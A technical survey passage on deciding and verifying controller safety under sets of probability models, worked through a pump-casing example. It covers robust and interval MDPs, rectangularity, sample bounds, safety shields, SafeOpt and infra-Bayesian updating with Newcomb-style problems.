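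Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a remedy in 1982. They attach a measure of reliability to each distribution and decide using only the distributions above a threshold that depends on the circumstances. They illustrate this with three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are evenly matched; in the second, you know nothing about either player; in the third, you know that one is much better but not which. A single prior may give each player a chance of 1/2 in all three matches. But the reliable distributions cluster around 1/2 in the first match, spread widely in the second and pile up near 0 and 1 in the third, so a cautious bettor would back a player at even odds only in the first.

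The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they don't discuss the reliability measure in much detail. Bengio and colleagues' plausible set uses posterior weight to measure reliability, but that weight depends on a prior, which the engineers hoped to avoid.

### Other ways to choose

Suppose the owner can also fit a steel sleeve, which costs 0.7 per run and cuts the chance of rupture above the rated pressure by a factor of 100. The table gives the expected payoffs under A, B and C, without theory E. The average weights them by 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

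| Option | A | B | C | Average | Lower expectation | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 0.9 | 0 | −49 | 0.32 | −49 | 49 |
| High pressure with sleeve | 0.299 | 0.29 | −0.2 | 0.293 | −0.2 | 0.601 |
| Ordinary pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The average favours high pressure without the sleeve, and maximin favours ordinary pressure.

Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one member of the set. Here it permits all three, since A favours high pressure, B the sleeve and C ordinary pressure. Levi thought this accurately described a conflict that the evidence doesn't settle. It is a very weak safety rule, because one optimistic theory is enough to permit the most dangerous option.

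Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, measures how far each option falls short of the best one available under each theory, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Here it picks the sleeve, because staying at ordinary pressure would forgo 0.9 if A is true. The rule doesn't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because bets I and II both have a worst regret of 1/3, and so do III and IV.

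Adding an option can also change the rule's choice, even if the rule doesn't recommend the new option. If the owner could bet against the casing's manufacturer, winning 1 if C is true and losing 10 otherwise, the regret of every other option under C would rise by 1, and the rule would switch from the sleeve to ordinary pressure. A bound on regret isn't a bound on harm, because the best available option may itself be terrible.

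The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, puts weights $w_i$ on the members and ranks options by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\phi\big(E_i(f)\big),$$

where $E_i(f)$ is the expected payoff under member $i$ and $\phi$ is an increasing function that curves downwards if the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-kx}$, the constant $k$ sets the strength of the dislike. As $k$ approaches zero, the model agrees with the average and chooses high pressure. It switches to the sleeve at about $k = 0.002$ and to ordinary pressure at about $k = 23$, and for very large $k$ it behaves like maximin. This solves the problem of implausible members, since a tiny weight has little effect unless $k$ is large. But the engineers must supply the weights, and the resulting score is not a floor under the payoff.

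The owner can use the worst-case bound without choosing by maximin. The highest chance of rupture over the set is 50% for high pressure, 0.5% with the sleeve and 0% at ordinary pressure, so the 1% limit rules out only high pressure without the sleeve. The owner could then choose between the other two on the posterior average, which favours the sleeve. If the weights are badly wrong, this choice may cost the owner money, but the chance of rupture on each run stays at or below 0.5% as long as the true distribution is in the set.

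## How can a policy be verified against a whole set of transition models?

The 0.5% limit for the sleeved casing covers one run. Over many runs the risk adds up, and each run can leave the pump in a different condition. The owner therefore needs a limit on the chance of rupture over a sequence of decisions, and the limit has to hold for every model in the set.

Engineers usually describe such sequences with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the reward for each step, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything else that matters, such as wear on the casing, has to be part of the state.

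A robust MDP replaces the single list of transition probabilities with a set of such lists. Verifying a policy means calculating its worst result over the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) worked out much of the theory. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) started from the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly.

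### The robust Bellman recursion

Let $h_n(s)$ be the chance of harm within $n$ steps from state $s$, if the controller acts as safely as it can and the transition probabilities are the worst in the set. In a harmful state $h_n$ is 1. In any other state $h_0$ is 0, and

$$h_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,h_n(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions over the next state after action $a$. To verify a given policy, engineers drop the minimum and use the policy's own action. For rewards, the maximum and minimum swap places:

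$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\gamma < 1$ discounts later rewards. The literature calls the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "nature".

In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an intact casing can stay intact, crack or rupture during a high-pressure run, and a cracked casing has a 50% chance of bursting even if the controller stops the pump at once.

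| State after the run | Interval | Chance of harm from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptured | 0.0001 to 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Cracked | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sound | 0.98 to 1 | 0 | 0.987 |

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure for the last column. Each next state first gets its lower limit, which leaves 0.0189 of the probability to distribute. The worst state then gets as much of this as its upper limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until none is left. Here rupture gets 0.0029, cracking gets 0.009 and the sound state gets the rest. The worst-case chance of harm is $0.003 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.008$, within the owner's 1% limit. Repeating the calculation for up to ten high-pressure runs, with a stop at the first crack, gives about 7.5%.

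In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui claimed that robustness requires practically no extra computing. But in Iyengar's tests, which used a different kind of set and unoptimised code, the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

Iyengar also measured how much reward a robust policy gives up on problems where the decision-maker chooses when to stop a random process. With sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimated probabilities were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case.

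Robust model checking extends the recursion to properties that involve order and time, such as "the controller never raises the pressure until the relief valve has opened". Engineers write the property in linear temporal logic (LTL) and convert it into a small automaton that tracks how much of the property has been met or broken so far. Adding the automaton's state to the MDP's state turns the question back into one about reaching certain states. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm implement the algorithms. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) applies them to systems with continuous states by approximating each system with a finite interval MDP.

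An interval with a lower bound of zero leaves open whether a transition can happen at all. This makes little difference over ten runs. Over endless identical runs, however, the casing never bursts if the rupture chance is zero, but eventually bursts if the chance is any fixed positive number. Suilen and colleagues therefore exclude such intervals from their definition. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend verification to all LTL properties and find that the methods differ sharply depending on the structure of the intervals.

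### Rectangularity

The recursion takes the worst distribution separately at each state and action. It gives the exact worst case only if the distributions can vary independently across states and actions, a condition called rectangularity. Interval MDPs always satisfy it, but real uncertainty often doesn't.

Suppose a pump has to start and then stop, and both steps depend on the unknown thickness of its oil. The start succeeds with probability $p$ and the stop with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The oil is the same for both steps, so the chance that both succeed is $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.24. The recursion instead uses the worst case for each step separately, which is 0.4 for the start (at $p = 0.4$) and 0.4 for the stop (at $p = 0.6$). The result is 0.16, which no single value of $p$ can produce. An owner who requires a 20% chance of success would wrongly reject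 the policy.

The enlarged set still contains every model in the original, so the error is on the side of caution, but it can be large. Under the earlier theory E, only ordinary runs can rupture the casing (60%), and under C, only high-pressure runs can (50%). For one run at each pressure, the worst-case probability of a rupture is 60% if a single theory holds throughout, and 80% if the theory can change between runs.

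Iyengar makes the same point with a version of Ellsberg's urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A rectangular set allows one proportion of blue to green for the announcement and another for the final colour, so the chance of red, which is actually 1/3, ranges from 1/9 to 1. Iyengar thinks rectangularity is often reasonable when the system never returns to the same state, because the sources of uncertainty in different periods are typically independent. It is more doubtful when the system returns to a state before its probabilities have had time to change, as in a data network.

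A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately at each state but allows its choices for different actions there to depend on each other. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number helps one action as much as it hurts the other. The agent's worst-case reward is 55 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing, and 75 if nature has to choose first. Evaluating a policy takes polynomial time for convex sets of either kind.

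Without any rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the classic puzzle of whether a traveller can follow a road map through every town exactly once and return home. The towns are the states, and the reward is 1 for every visit home. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, subject to the condition that the probabilities on the roads into each town add up to 1, like those on the roads out. Under that condition, the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of towns. The discounted reward reaches its lowest possible value only if the traveller always returns after exactly that many steps, which requires a complete tour. A fast algorithm for calculating the worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

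Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty, because unless P = NP, no algorithm can reach arbitrary accuracy in time polynomial in the problem's size and the number of digits required (*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, 2023). This hardness result doesn't apply to some useful sets, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows this for sets whose size is bounded in an $L_p$ norm. Otherwise, engineers can enlarge the set until it is rectangular and accept a looser bound.

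The best policy may also need memory. Suppose the pump has two relief valves, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. A controller that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random before each run, so it picks the working valve half the time. A controller that remembers what happened on the first run picks the right valve from then on. Grand-Clément shows that the policy with memory has a strictly better worst case in a small MDP of this form. The advantage disappears if nature can swap the valves before each run. Iyengar proved that, for memoryless policies and sets that are rectangular in both states and actions, the worst case is the same whether nature must stick to one model or can change it at every step.

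### Learning the set from data

The simplest case is a step that has never failed in testing. If its true chance of failure is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ for which this is below 5% are implausible, which leaves an upper limit of

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no failures in 1,000 trials, $u$ is 0.003. If the controller takes that step 100 times, the limit on the chance of at least one failure is $1 - (1-u)^{100}$, or 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 298 trials without a failure for each step in the sequence, or about 29,800 for 100 steps.

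The calculation requires independent trials with the same fixed chance of failure. Tests on a single casing don't meet this condition if the question is about all casings, because 29,800 safe runs on a sound casing give little information about the next one from the factory. The calculation also requires that, in use, the chance of failure at each step, given no failure so far, is no higher than it was in the trials. The 100 steps don't otherwise need to be independent. Wear breaks this second condition, and so does the trap, whose casing would pass all 29,800 trials and burst on run one million.

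Engineers could instead test whole sequences. If 299 sequences of 100 steps pass without a failure, the chance that another sequence contains a failure is at most 1%, again with 95% confidence. This takes 29,900 steps, almost the same number as before. Only the sequences need to be independent and alike, so the bound holds even if the system wears during a sequence. But it covers only the tested policy, whereas a model of the individual steps can be used to check a policy that nobody has run.

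A model with many states needs many more trials. Suppose the 100 steps pass through 100 different states, each with its own unknown chance of failure. If the engineers compute a separate interval for each state and divide the 5% error probability among them, each state needs about 75,600 failure-free trials, or 7.6 million in total. If they instead bound only the product of the 100 success probabilities, they need 299 trials per state. The resulting set isn't rectangular, because it allows one state to be riskier only if others are safer. In this example, rectangular intervals need about 250 times as many trials.

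Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn an entire interval MDP in this way. They sample every action in every state in a simulator and use standard Clopper-Pearson intervals, which also handle trials with some failures and give a lower as well as an upper limit. If each interval fails to contain the true probability with probability at most $\tau$ and there are $\psi$ transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. A model with 100 states and 10 actions can have 100,000 transitions, so 95% overall confidence requires $\tau = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is then about 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

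Grand-Clément notes that if a set of transition models has a 95% probability of containing the true model, the policy with the best worst case over that set has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well in reality as its calculated worst case. As with Bengio and colleagues' plausible set, searching through any number of policies does not weaken this guarantee.

Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The second assumption is a strong one for safety, because rare failures can violate it. If engineers assume that anything the pump can do happens in at least 0.4% of runs, 1,000 safe runs are enough to remove rupture from the model. But a casing that bursts in 0.1% of runs would have a 37% chance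 of lasting 1,000 runs without bursting.

### How many samples does a good policy need?

For an ordinary MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, every method needs roughly $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a policy whose total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100 and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about a billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a robust MDP needs no more than this order of samples if its set of transition models is small enough.

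Results for average reward over an endless sequence are newer. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a sample bound that also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only for systems that forget their starting state at a uniform rate and for sets of limited size. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives procedures whose sample counts match the theoretical minimum when each state and action has its own set, defined by total variation.

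All these results assume that the learner can sample any state and action from a simulator. This is reasonable for a grid or a game, but not for a real pump, which would have to be put into its most dangerous state repeatedly. If the simulator is a learned model, more samples narrow the intervals around the simulator's probabilities but do not correct its errors.

### Shields

A shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds one from an upper limit on the probability of harm from each state. It assumes that the engineers know the safety-relevant part of the transition model, which it calls a strong assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the known model with learned intervals.

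The shield keeps a violation budget, which is the highest probability of future harm the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at the owner's limit. Before acting, the agent must assign a new budget to each possible next state. Each new budget must be at least the risk that remains in that state under the safest policy, and the worst-case average of the new budgets can't exceed the current budget.

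With the pump's earlier intervals and a 1% limit, one high-pressure run uses at least 0.008 of the budget. If the casing survives intact, the agent has $(0.01 - 0.008)/0.987$, or about 0.002, left. The shield blocks the agent from choosing a second high-pressure run with certainty, but the agent may still choose one at random with probability up to about 25%. After that, the controller must stay at ordinary pressure. The budget limits the total risk over the whole sequence.

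Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under every model in the set. When the set is learned, the safety result holds on the true MDP with the same confidence as the intervals, during and after training. They tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action.

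The robust shields met the safety threshold in every environment. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy qualified, and the robust method couldn't produce a shield. Each safety measurement came from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a failure would only support an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate, so the tests are weak evidence compared with the proof.

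*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds a shield from a learned MDP. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns a monitor for a running system and proves that the monitor converges to an ideal one. Bahmani and colleagues derive probabilistic guarantees for temporal properties when the intervals come from sampled data.

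The number of states still seriously limits verification. Iyengar's largest test had 2,000 states with 10 actions each. A plant with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, and sampling one action 20,000 times in each would take $2 \times 10^{14}$ samples. Engineers can reduce the number of states by merging those that differ only in ways irrelevant to safety, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow, but they have to know which differences are irrelevant.

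### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

If nobody has tried an action, an interval model allows any chance of rupture from 0 to 1, so the shield blocks the action. Another family of methods can approve untried actions by assuming that similar actions have similar results.

SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. The algorithm uses the measurements so far to calculate a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every input $x$, and tries only inputs whose lower limit, $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, is above the safety threshold. Each measurement can reveal further inputs that are safe to try.

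The factor $\beta$ depends on $B$, an assumed upper bound on the unknown function's norm in the space of functions that the kernel defines. Roughly, the norm is large if the function is large or changes abruptly. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates the theorem that, if the bound is valid, every input SafeOpt tries is safe with high probability, and with certainty if the measurements have no noise, in which case $\beta = B$.

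Suppose engineers measure the margin between the pressure in the pump and the pressure at which its casing would burst. At an untried setting, the mean margin is 3 bar and the standard deviation is 1 bar. With noise-free data and $B = 2$, the lower limit is 1 bar, so SafeOpt can try the setting, but with $B = 4$ the lower limit is −1 bar and it cannot. If the engineers assume $B = 2$ when the true value is 4, the algorithm can approve a setting that bursts the casing.

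*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers can't currently derive a valid bound $B$ from the knowledge they typically have. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an invalid bound easily leads to safety violations, and a very cautious one can leave the algorithm with no further inputs to try. The 2024 paper also argues that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners consider reliable.

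Some researchers estimate the bound from data instead. *PACSBO* (2024) drops the assumption that a tight bound is known in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) generates random functions and uses their norms to produce an overestimate of the true function's norm. Its proof assumes that the true norm and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. For the pump, this means that the real casing's margin is no more jagged than we would expect from the random functions. A sudden drop in strength just above the rated pressure would violate that assumption, and measurements below that pressure might not reveal it.

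## What does infra-Bayesianism add to sets of distributions?

Engineers verify a robust policy before the pump starts, but the controller keeps learning while it runs. If its belief is a set of distributions, the obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately, but a controller that does this and then replans by maximin may abandon the plan the engineers verified. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism adds two numbers to each distribution in the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor), sets out the theory.

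### An urn in two stages

The problem appears in Ellsberg's urn if the player learns something between the draw and the payout. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a maximin player prefers betting on black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, to betting on red or yellow, whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3.

Someone now looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the player swap bets. Let $x$ be the chance of black before the announcement, which is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution gives

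$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + x}, \qquad P(\text{black}) = \frac{x}{1/3 + x}.$$

The chance of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for the red-or-yellow bet and 0 for the black-or-yellow bet, so the player swaps to red-or-yellow.

Both bets pay on yellow, so a player who starts with black-or-yellow and swaps whenever the ball isn't yellow wins on red or yellow. Swapping in response to this true information lowers the player's guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. A decision-maker is called dynamically consistent if, after any observation, it still wants to follow the plan that was best at the start.

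The player can avoid the swap by choosing a complete plan at the start and never reconsidering it, but the plan must then cover every possible observation. Rectangular sets, which the robust Bellman recursion uses, also avoid the swap, by letting the proportion of black to yellow differ between the announcement and the payout. The floor for black-or-yellow is then 0 from the start, so the player picks red-or-yellow and keeps it. The player's choices are consistent, but a bet that 60 of the 90 balls win has a floor of 0.

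### A scale and an offset

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a finite version of the theory that is enough for the urn. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda \ge 0$ is a scale and $b \ge 0$ is an offset. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

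$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures. Its lower expectation of a payoff $f$, which takes values between 0 and 1, is the smallest value that any member gives. The set must be normalised so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

The extra numbers do their work when evidence arrives. Let $L$ be 1 on the outcomes that the observation allows and 0 on those it excludes, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent would have received on the excluded ones. The update is

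$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \mapsto \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The update removes the excluded part of each distribution without scaling the rest back up, so the scale records how probable the observation was. It moves the value of the excluded part into the offset, which keeps track of the expected utility in the scenarios that didn't happen, as Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Finally, it normalises the result by shifting and rescaling the whole set at once, which can't change the order of the options.

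In the urn, the announcement leaves each a-measure with a weight of 1/3 on red and $x$ on black. Both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the offset is the chance of yellow, $2/3 - x$. The red-or-yellow bet is worth $1/3 + (2/3 - x) = 1 - x$, which has a minimum of $1/3$ at $x = 2/3$. The black-or-yellow bet is worth $x + (2/3 - x) = 2/3$ for every $x$. The set of a-measures is already normalised.

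| Floor | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After it, with each distribution updated separately | 1/3 | 0 |
| After it, with offsets | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Separate updating fails because it divides each distribution by its own probability of the evidence and discards its expected payoff on yellow. With few black balls, the black-or-yellow bet does badly if the ball isn't yellow, but the ball is usually yellow, and then the bet pays. The offset keeps that payoff in the calculation. With a single distribution this makes no difference, because the offset is the same for every option and normalising removes it, which leaves Bayes' rule.

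### The update depends on what the agent wants

If the bets had been on red alone or black alone, with nothing for yellow, every offset would be zero after the same announcement. Red would be worth 1/3 and black would be worth 0 in the worst case, so the player should back red, whereas with the earlier bets the player should back black. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian updating, the right belief after an observation therefore depends on the payoffs.

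It also depends on the agent's policy in situations that never arose. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin landed tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

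| Says on tails | Says on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, the agent should give the answer it would have given on tails. Updating each distribution separately gives both answers a worst-case value of 0, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. To update correctly, a controller has to know what it would have done in every branch it didn't enter, which is hard for a real machine.

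The updated score of 2/3 applies to the whole plan as seen from the start, so it still counts the yellow draws that the announcement has ruled out. It is not a lower bound on the player's chance of winning after the announcement, because if the urn has no black balls, the black-or-yellow bet is now certain to lose. An infra-Bayesian pump controller could likewise accept a high risk in its current situation because the plan that led there was safe enough overall. That is fine if the owner's 1% limit covers the whole plan, but an owner who wants the risk to stay below 1% after every observation has to impose that as a separate constraint.

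The theory's developers acknowledge that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an update rule equivalent to theirs in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between acts. They see their own contribution mainly as combining the rule with reinforcement learning.

### Mixtures and unions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which those bits are zero, and the other bits may follow a pattern too complicated for any computer. For the pump, a hypothesis might cap ruptures at 0.1% of runs at or below the rated pressure and leave the rate at higher pressures open. The theory handles non-realizability, where the truth isn't one of the learner's distributions, by requiring only that the truth lie inside one of the sets.

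The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture gives each infradistribution $\Psi_i$ a weight $w_i$, and its lower expectation is the weighted average of theirs:

$$\underline{E}_{\text{mix}}(f) = \sum_i w_i\,\underline{E}_{\Psi_i}(f).$$

A Knightian union puts the members of several sets into one set without weights, and its lower expectation is the lowest of the original sets' lower expectations. The agent can also nest unions and mixtures inside each other.

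With the pump's earlier payoffs, what the controller does depends on how the engineers combine A, B and C. In the last column of the table, they give the union of A and B a weight of 0.99 and C a weight of 0.01.

| Option | Mixture (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | Union | Union of A and B, mixed with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 0.32 | −49 | −0.49 |
| High pressure with sleeve | 0.293 | −0.2 | 0.285 |
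| Ordinary pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture selects high pressure, as the posterior average did, and the union selects ordinary pressure, as maximin did. The nested version selects the sleeve. (Shifting and rescaling these payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 wouldn't change any ranking.) Only the union's scores are lower bounds on expected payoff under all three theories. The nested version scores the sleeve at 0.285, but the sleeve's expected payoff is −0.2 if C is true. Using a mixture for any of the theories makes the scores depend on the weights again, which brings back the problems that the conventional weight of one third caused earlier. Infra-Bayesianism lets the engineers write down which of their doubts have probabilities and which don't, but it doesn't give them a way to sort their doubts into the two kinds.

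### Hypotheses of unavoidable doom

Infra-Bayesianism's developers argue that an agent planning for the worst case need not give up when it considers that a meteor could destroy everything. They say this hypothesis drops out of the decision because its outcome is the same whatever the agent does. Whether they are right depends on how the hypothesis enters the agent's belief.

A flood that ruins the plant whatever the controller does, with a payoff of −100, doesn't change the order of the controller's options. If the flood has a weight of 5% in a mixture, each option's score becomes 0.95 times its former score, minus 5. The flood also loses its weight once the controller sees that it has begun. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the gap between the best and worst scores the agent could still get under it, given the payoffs already counted for the excluded outcomes. For an ordinary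 distribution, that gap is the probability of the evidence, as in Bayes' rule. For the flood, the gap is zero because nothing the agent does matters any more.

In a union, the flood does affect the choice. Every option has a floor of −100, so they all tie, and maximin no longer rules out high pressure without the sleeve. The result is worse if the plant collects the reward for a high-pressure run before the water arrives. The floors are then −99 for high pressure without the sleeve, −99.7 with the sleeve and −100 for ordinary pressure, so the controller picks the most dangerous option. If the same flood instead has a weight of 5% in a mixture, with a union of A, B and C as the other 95%, the scores are about −51.5, −5.2 and −5 in the same order, and the controller stays at ordinary pressure.

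The developers draw the same distinction and recommend ordinary probability for the meteor. That is sensible for making decisions, but a hypothesis that doesn't affect the decision is still part of the risk. If the flood has a 5% chance, no option meets a 1% limit on harm, so the verifier has to either count the flood or state that the limit covers only harm the controller could have prevented.

### When the environment responds to the policy

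A robust MDP models how the environment responds to the controller's actions, but people may also respond to what they expect the controller to do, as when human drivers anticipate an autonomous car's driving style. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that reinforcement learning agents that learn a value for each action may never settle on the best policy in such environments.

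Newcomb's problem is the standard test case. An agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one holding \$1,000. The closed box holds \$1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Since the contents are already fixed, it recommends taking both boxes, and agents who follow it leave with \$1,000.

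In Newcomb's problem, infra-Bayesianism represents the predictor as Knightian uncertainty about its prediction. Diffractor and Vanessa add the Nirvana trick, which gives an agent an enormous or infinite reward if it acts against the prediction, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case. Taking one box yields either \$1 million or Nirvana, and taking both yields either \$1,000 or Nirvana. A maximin agent therefore compares worst cases of \$1 million and \$1,000 and takes one box.

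*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward, which seems artificial because nobody ever receives it, with a contradiction. If a state records one prediction and the agent does something else, the state has no successor, so the probability of that path disappears. The formalism counts losses instead of rewards, and the missing probability adds no loss, so the worst case again avoids that path.

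A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this is just evidential decision theory, under which an agent picks the action that would be the best news and also takes one box. The reply was that the two agree here but disagree on counterfactual mugging. In the version Kosoy gave on AXRP, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100, and on tails it pays \$1 million if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that pays expects \$499,950 and one that refuses expects nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, agents following evidential or causal decision theory refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its offset still includes \$500,000 from the tails branch. The case has the same structure as the two-stage urn.

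The method fails if the agent can never prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind when it sees the larger box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the larger box empty. The agent never sees a full box and can't contradict the prediction, so this bad case remains in the set. Kosoy calls the condition for success fairness, meaning that the environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has zero probability. Adding a little random noise, which sometimes fills the box regardless of the prediction, restores the right answer, though she calls that remedy somewhat hacky.

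### A working agent and a trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues published the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent in a May 2026 workshop paper. Their agent handles decisions that have finitely many outcomes and don't change the state of the world. An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but a lower expectation depends only on its corner points. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program can store a short list of them. When given a single a-measure with the same prior as a Bayesian agent, the agent behaved identically to the Bayesian one on four slot-machine problems.

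Two of their tests are weaker evidence than they may appear. In one, the agent chooses between an arm that gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which has the higher minimum probability. The Bayesian agents that did worse each had a prior concentrated on one extreme corner of the range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. In the other test, a version of Newcomb's problem with \$1 and \$10, the agent correctly took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test involved no learning or Knightian uncertainty.

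The trap bandit is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe world" and "risky world" as a Knightian union, with ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm. The Bayesian agents in the table assign a prior probability to the risky world and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the truth.

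| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
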